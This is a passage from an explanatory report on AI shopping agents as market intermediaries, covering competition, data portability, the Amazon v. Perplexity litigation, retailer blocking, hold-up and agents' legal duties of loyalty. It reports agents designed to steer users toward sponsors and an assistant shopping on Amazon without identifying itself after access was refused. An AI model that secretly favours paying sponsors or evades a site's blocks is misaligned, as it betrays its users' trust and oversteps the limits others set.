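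A contract could require a fixed list of questions, as long as its author knew in advance what might matter to each buyer. Alternatively, a second assistant with no sponsor could choose the questions, but the buyer would have to be sure that nobody was paying it.

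## Do competition and law restrain AI intermediaries?

Users who distrust an AI assistant may be able to switch to another or take its operator to court. Researchers disagree about how much the threat of switching will restrain operators. Some expect agents to eliminate much of the rent that online platforms now collect, while others expect the agents' owners to collect even more.

### Two forecasts

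The optimistic forecast is based on AI agents making communication easier. Platforms such as Amazon and Expedia can charge fees partly because buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other and explaining what they want. Someone unhappy with their tax adviser may stay just to avoid describing their finances to a new one. An AI agent could describe those finances to fifty advisers at once, and each adviser's agent could reply with an offer.

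*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi and co-authors, discusses the extreme version of this idea. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that firms exist partly because using markets is costly. If switching became easy enough, platforms would still do useful work such as screening sellers and settling disputes, but they would have to compete for that work and could charge little more than it cost. Shahidi and co-authors also expect new problems, such as congestion when agents flood sellers with requests.

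*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) predicts that platform companies will seek a return on their investment by designing agents that favour their own products or those of paying partners. These companies already have the users, data and money to build successful agents, and they can buy or undercut newcomers. People can sometimes escape a platform today, for example by arranging a second stay directly with an Airbnb host, but the paper expects them to have fewer such chances once an agent handles their everyday transactions.

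The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, also expects agents to become the next internet middlemen. In its announcement of *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, it warns that an agent may know more about what a traveller would pay for a ticket than the airline does.

Both sides accept that agents can make searching easier. They disagree about who will benefit, which depends on whether users can leave an agent, use several at once and rely on them to compare offers. Kapoor and colleagues think their forecast is avoidable and propose "agent advocates", which would run on the user's own hardware or in a private cloud and serve only the user.

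### Leaving an agent and taking its memory along

An agent's stored memory lets it charge more than its rivals, by as much as it would cost the user to train a replacement. If the user could transfer most of that memory to a new agent, the old one could charge only slightly more than its rivals.

European data-protection law gives people the right to get a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided to a company and to pass it to another company. Regulators interpret this as covering records of a person's activity, but not the conclusions the company has drawn from them. Users could therefore take their conversations to a new agent, but perhaps not the old agent's estimate of how much extra they would pay for fast delivery.

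A new agent could probably rebuild much of a user's profile from years of conversation records, since a model in Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment could roughly estimate a shopper's price limit from a single negotiation. Users can also ask their old assistant to write out what it knows about them and paste the answer into a rival. But they cannot easily check that the answer is complete, and the old assistant's operator has little reason to make it complete.

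Competition to recruit users may give them some of the rent in advance, even if they cannot leave later. An operator that expects to earn an extra 5 from each user could spend up to 5 to attract one, perhaps by offering a free service. Merchants gain nothing from this spending and may have to fund it.

### Using several agents at once

Suppose three shopping agents each serve a third of all buyers, each buyer uses only one agent, and a merchant can reach those buyers only through their agents. If the merchant earns 30 on a sale before commission, it would pay almost 30 to avoid losing that sale. In this situation, which economists call a competitive bottleneck, the agents compete fiercely for buyers, but each controls merchants' access to its own users.

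If buyers consulted two agents before each purchase, a merchant could reject the more expensive agent and still reach those buyers through the other. Using several agents therefore protects merchants as well as users, but users have little reason to consider the benefit to merchants when deciding whether to use more than one.

Few shoppers seem to depend on an agent this much yet. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that about 61 million American consumers start their shopping research with AI, but 59.7 percent of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. An assistant that only gives advice can steer these shoppers but cannot block their purchases.

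OpenAI tried to take a larger role in shopping with Instant Checkout, which let people buy without leaving ChatGPT. Melissa Bridgeford, who runs a company that makes shopping agents, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI then moved away from the feature and that early partners such as Walmart pulled out. Her business gives her an interest in describing the attempt as a failure. Still, ChatGPT's huge number of users did not quickly make it an indispensable checkout.

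### Do agents compare offers?

Competition also requires agents to choose the better offer. Microsoft researchers tested whether they do in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace. The leading models of 2025 came close to the best possible results under ideal search conditions, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave businesses that responded quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage over those that offered better quality.

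A few agents that accept the first offer they receive could be enough to raise prices. Suppose two sellers have equally good lathes that cost them 60 each, and buyers value a lathe at 100. One seller asks for 70, and the other's offer always arrives first. If the faster seller asked for slightly less than 70, it would win every buyer and earn about 10 from each. If it asked for almost 100, it would win only the buyers whose agents accept the first offer, but would earn about 40 from each. The higher price is more profitable if more than a quarter of the agents accept the first offer.

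A broker could exploit buyers' agents that favor early offers, even if it never alters the messages it carries. It could charge a seller for delivering that seller's offer a second early, much as traders pay for a place at the front of an Ethereum block. A buyer's agent could avoid this by collecting offers until a fixed deadline and then comparing them all at once.

Newer studies give mixed results. The AI consumers tested by Erlei and Meub sought out low prices, but the models tested by Buecheler and colleagues still tended to choose the first product listed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's product advice was inconsistent, which also suggests that it does not compare the market thoroughly.

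### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent can compare a store's prices only if it can access the store. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been in litigation since November 2025 over whether an agent needs the store's permission to do so.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products on its site. The assistant shopped there anyway, without sending the signal that would have let Amazon identify and block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately altered the signal after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

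In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied that easier shopping should please Amazon, and accused the company of caring more about "serving you ads, sponsored results, and influencing your purchasing decisions" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It later told the appeals court that Amazon was also trying to protect its own AI tools from competition (Atkins, 2026).

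Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge said the case was close but ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended that order and then cancelled it on 4 August.

#### Who was using the store?

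The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity argued that the user had. It compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, where the shopper is the one accessing the site even when Safari fills in their address and payment details. Amazon replied that Comet's assistant acted autonomously under instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity was responsible for what it did.

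Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, agreed with Perplexity. He reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers also never communicated directly with Amazon's, so in his view the user had entered the store with the assistant's help.

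The court was also cautious because the hacking law is mainly criminal, and courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's interpretation, ordinary customers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity access the store.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the court thought customers might blame the assistant for that. It concluded that keeping the assistant out would reduce consumer choice.

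Smith stressed that the ruling is narrow. It does not set general rules for AI agents, and Perplexity could still be liable on other grounds. A court might reach a different answer if new evidence showed that Perplexity had more control over the assistant. Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, welcomed the decision but warned that Perplexity still faced other legal problems.

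#### After the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to.

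Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant could use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

The August ruling therefore protects agents from one kind of lawsuit but does not require stores to serve them. A store that can recognize an agent can block it without going to court.

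### Which agents stores let in

Retailers differ in how much of a sale they let outside AI agents handle. PYMNTS reports that the shopping channel QVC lets outside agents complete purchases. Tapestry, a fashion company, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout. When someone chooses a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket, so Walmart gains a customer from Gemini without letting Google handle the sale.

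Amazon is the most prominent retailer to block AI companies' crawlers and shopping agents. In November 2025 it blocked two more of OpenAI's crawlers, including the one that fetches live information when a ChatGPT user asks a question, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). It is also blocking Meta's shopping agent and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). As the holiday season began in November 2026, Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) still described a divided market.

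Amazon also has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which completes purchases on other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. Some retailers told The Information that they thought Amazon was using bots to collect their listings, sometimes with out-of-date details. Amazon says retailers can opt out at any time. This is consistent with its position that agents should respect a refusal, but it puts the burden of refusing on the retailer.

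Glossy lists security, fraud, reliability and lost advertising revenue as retailers' reasons for keeping agents out. An agent that goes straight to the best product either doesn't see sponsored listings or ignores them.

### When a store's veto becomes hold-up

A store that can exclude agents can hold up the companies that build them. Suppose a developer spends 8 adapting its agent to one store, and customers will then pay 20 for the agent's help there. Once the agent is adapted, the store could demand nearly all of the 20 and threaten to block the agent if the developer refuses, much as the aquarium could offer its seller almost nothing. A developer that expected this would not adapt its agent.

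Perplexity's case looks more like the exclusion of a potential rival than hold-up. Amazon had refused access before Comet's release, so Perplexity knew the risk when it launched, and Amazon's stated demand is that the agents leave, not that they pay. Amazon could still demand payment for access later. Hold-up might also arise if a new store welcomed agents while it was trying to attract customers, then began charging the agents once they had adapted to it.

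Stores can hold up shoppers too. A shopper who has paid for a year's membership may have counted on using an agent. They can still shop without one, so the store can take at most what the agent's help was worth to them.

A store that charges outside agents for access may not be extracting a rent. Suppose an agent saves a shopper effort worth 5 but costs the store 3 in lost advertising revenue. The store could charge anything from 3 to 5 and leave both sides no worse off. Whether the store deserves the 3 depends on what the advertising did. The charge resembles a fee if the advertising paid for the website, but if the advertising made money by steering shoppers to worse products, the store would be asking for compensation for a rent it could no longer collect.

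The veto also partly protects stores from agents. If a store had to admit every agent, and most of its customers came through one, that agent's operator could demand a commission to keep sending customers. Walmart's arrangement with Gemini seems designed partly to avoid such dependence. But if the agent and the store both became indispensable to the same shopper, they would form a chain of two critical intermediaries, and more deals could fail.

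American competition law rarely forces a company to deal with a rival, so a developer facing a veto would probably need a signed contract before adapting its agent.

### What human agents owe their clients

Long before AI, courts dealt with brokers who took money from the other side of a deal. A person who agrees to act for someone else in a position of trust owes them a duty of loyalty. The agent must not secretly profit from the position or act for both sides of a deal unless both give informed consent.

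The English courts enforce this strictly. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), a company negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of buyers and received a €10 million commission from the seller without properly telling the buyers. The UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the buyers, who did not need to prove that they had overpaid by that amount. This removes the hardest part of the case for a buyer who cannot tell what the lathe would have cost without the broker's influence, although the buyer still has to find out about the payment.

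The duty is weaker when everyone knows that an agent serves many clients. In *Kelly v Cooper*, a Bermuda case from the early 1990s, an estate agent was selling two neighbouring houses for different owners. The agent did not tell one owner that a buyer had already agreed to buy the other house, information that could have helped that owner get a higher price. The Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, found no breach, because estate agents normally act for competing sellers and must keep each one's information confidential. A company whose AI agents serve thousands of competing merchants would have a similar argument.

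The case is harder when one company runs the agents on both sides of a sale, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. A standard clause in the terms of service might not count as informed consent if neither side understood that the company could see both sides' price limits. In any case, a duty of loyalty protects only the client, so it does not help a merchant that faces hold-up by a perfectly loyal shopping agent.

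### Secret commissions on car loans

Many British car buyers get their loan through the dealer, and courts have had to decide whether the dealer owes them any loyalty. The lender pays the dealer a commission. Under some arrangements, the dealer could choose the interest rate and earned more by setting it higher. In 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders, estimated that such an arrangement could add about £1,100 in interest to a typical four-year loan of £10,000. It banned these arrangements in 2021.

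Three customers sued their lenders over undisclosed or poorly disclosed commissions paid to the car dealers who arranged their loans. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled for all three, which alarmed lenders because millions of people had similar loans. The Supreme Court largely reversed that decision on 1 August 2025, in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*. It held that the dealers had not promised to put their customers' interests first, because a dealer is visibly trying to sell a car at a profit and arranges the loan as part of that sale. The dealers therefore owed no duty of loyalty, and the commissions were not bribes.

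One customer, Marcus Johnson, still won under a separate law against unfair credit relationships. The commission on his loan was £1,650.95, a quarter of the amount borrowed and 55 percent of the total charge for credit. He was also given paperwork implying that the dealer would choose from a panel of lenders, when one lender had the right to the first offer. The court ordered the lender to pay Johnson the amount of the commission, with interest.

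When the Financial Conduct Authority consulted on a compensation scheme in October 2025, it estimated that about 14 million loan agreements had been unfair. It expected compensation to average about £700 per agreement and total £8.2 billion. The proposed scheme covered loans going back to April 2007, so some customers had waited more than 18 years. Courts and regulators can recover large sums from intermediaries' clients and partners, but the prospect of this did not stop the practice.

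Unlike a car dealer, an AI shopping assistant may have nothing of its own to sell, and its operator may advertise it as working for its users. A court could more easily find that such an operator had promised loyalty, though the operator could try to disclaim that promise in its terms. But Johnson's fallback was a law that covers only credit, so someone who bought a lathe through a sponsored assistant would have to rely on more general rules against misleading consumers.

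### Who owes the duty when the agent is software?

Software cannot owe anyone a duty, so any duty has to fall on a person or a company. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal readily rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. But that chatbot worked openly for the airline, whereas a shopping assistant's user, operator and developer may all be different parties.

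The argument that helped Perplexity against Amazon could hurt users in a dispute over secret commissions. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that its assistant had no intent beyond what the user directed. If that were always true, an operator accused of steering could reply that the user had shopped and merely used a tool. That defence could still fail, because the court declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts. A hidden instruction to favour a sponsor would be strong evidence that the operator, not the user, had directed that part of the assistant's work.

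The Open Markets Institute wants lawmakers to hold AI agents to the same duties as human agents who do the same jobs. It also recommends audits and rules that let competing systems work together. A duty would be easiest to apply where the assistant had a hidden commission. It would be harder to apply where training had led the assistant to favor certain sellers, because its operator might not know about the preference or profit from it.

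### What regulators can already enforce

US federal law recognizes contracts that software makes without human review, as long as the software's actions are legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include telling users that an assistant is impartial while taking payments that influence its advice. Neither rule gives an assistant's operator a general duty to find the user the best deal.

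The European Union requires companies to disclose when someone has paid for a higher place in search results. Such a payment could be harder to notice when an assistant recommends a single product than when a page lists many, even if it had the same effect. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by forbidding the largest platforms to favour their own products in rankings and requiring them to let users transfer their data. The Act can cover virtual assistants, but these duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated.

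Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break consumer law up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. In October 2025 it also gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the authority impose special rules of conduct on the company. The designation covered the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant, which the authority said it would keep under review.

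These rules mostly protect consumers from deception and help them switch. A merchant whose commission rises after it has rebuilt its systems is not a consumer, and the operator may have announced the increase openly, so the merchant would have to rely on its contract or on competition law, which can be slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its advertising business in January 2023 and did not get an order on remedies until September 2026.
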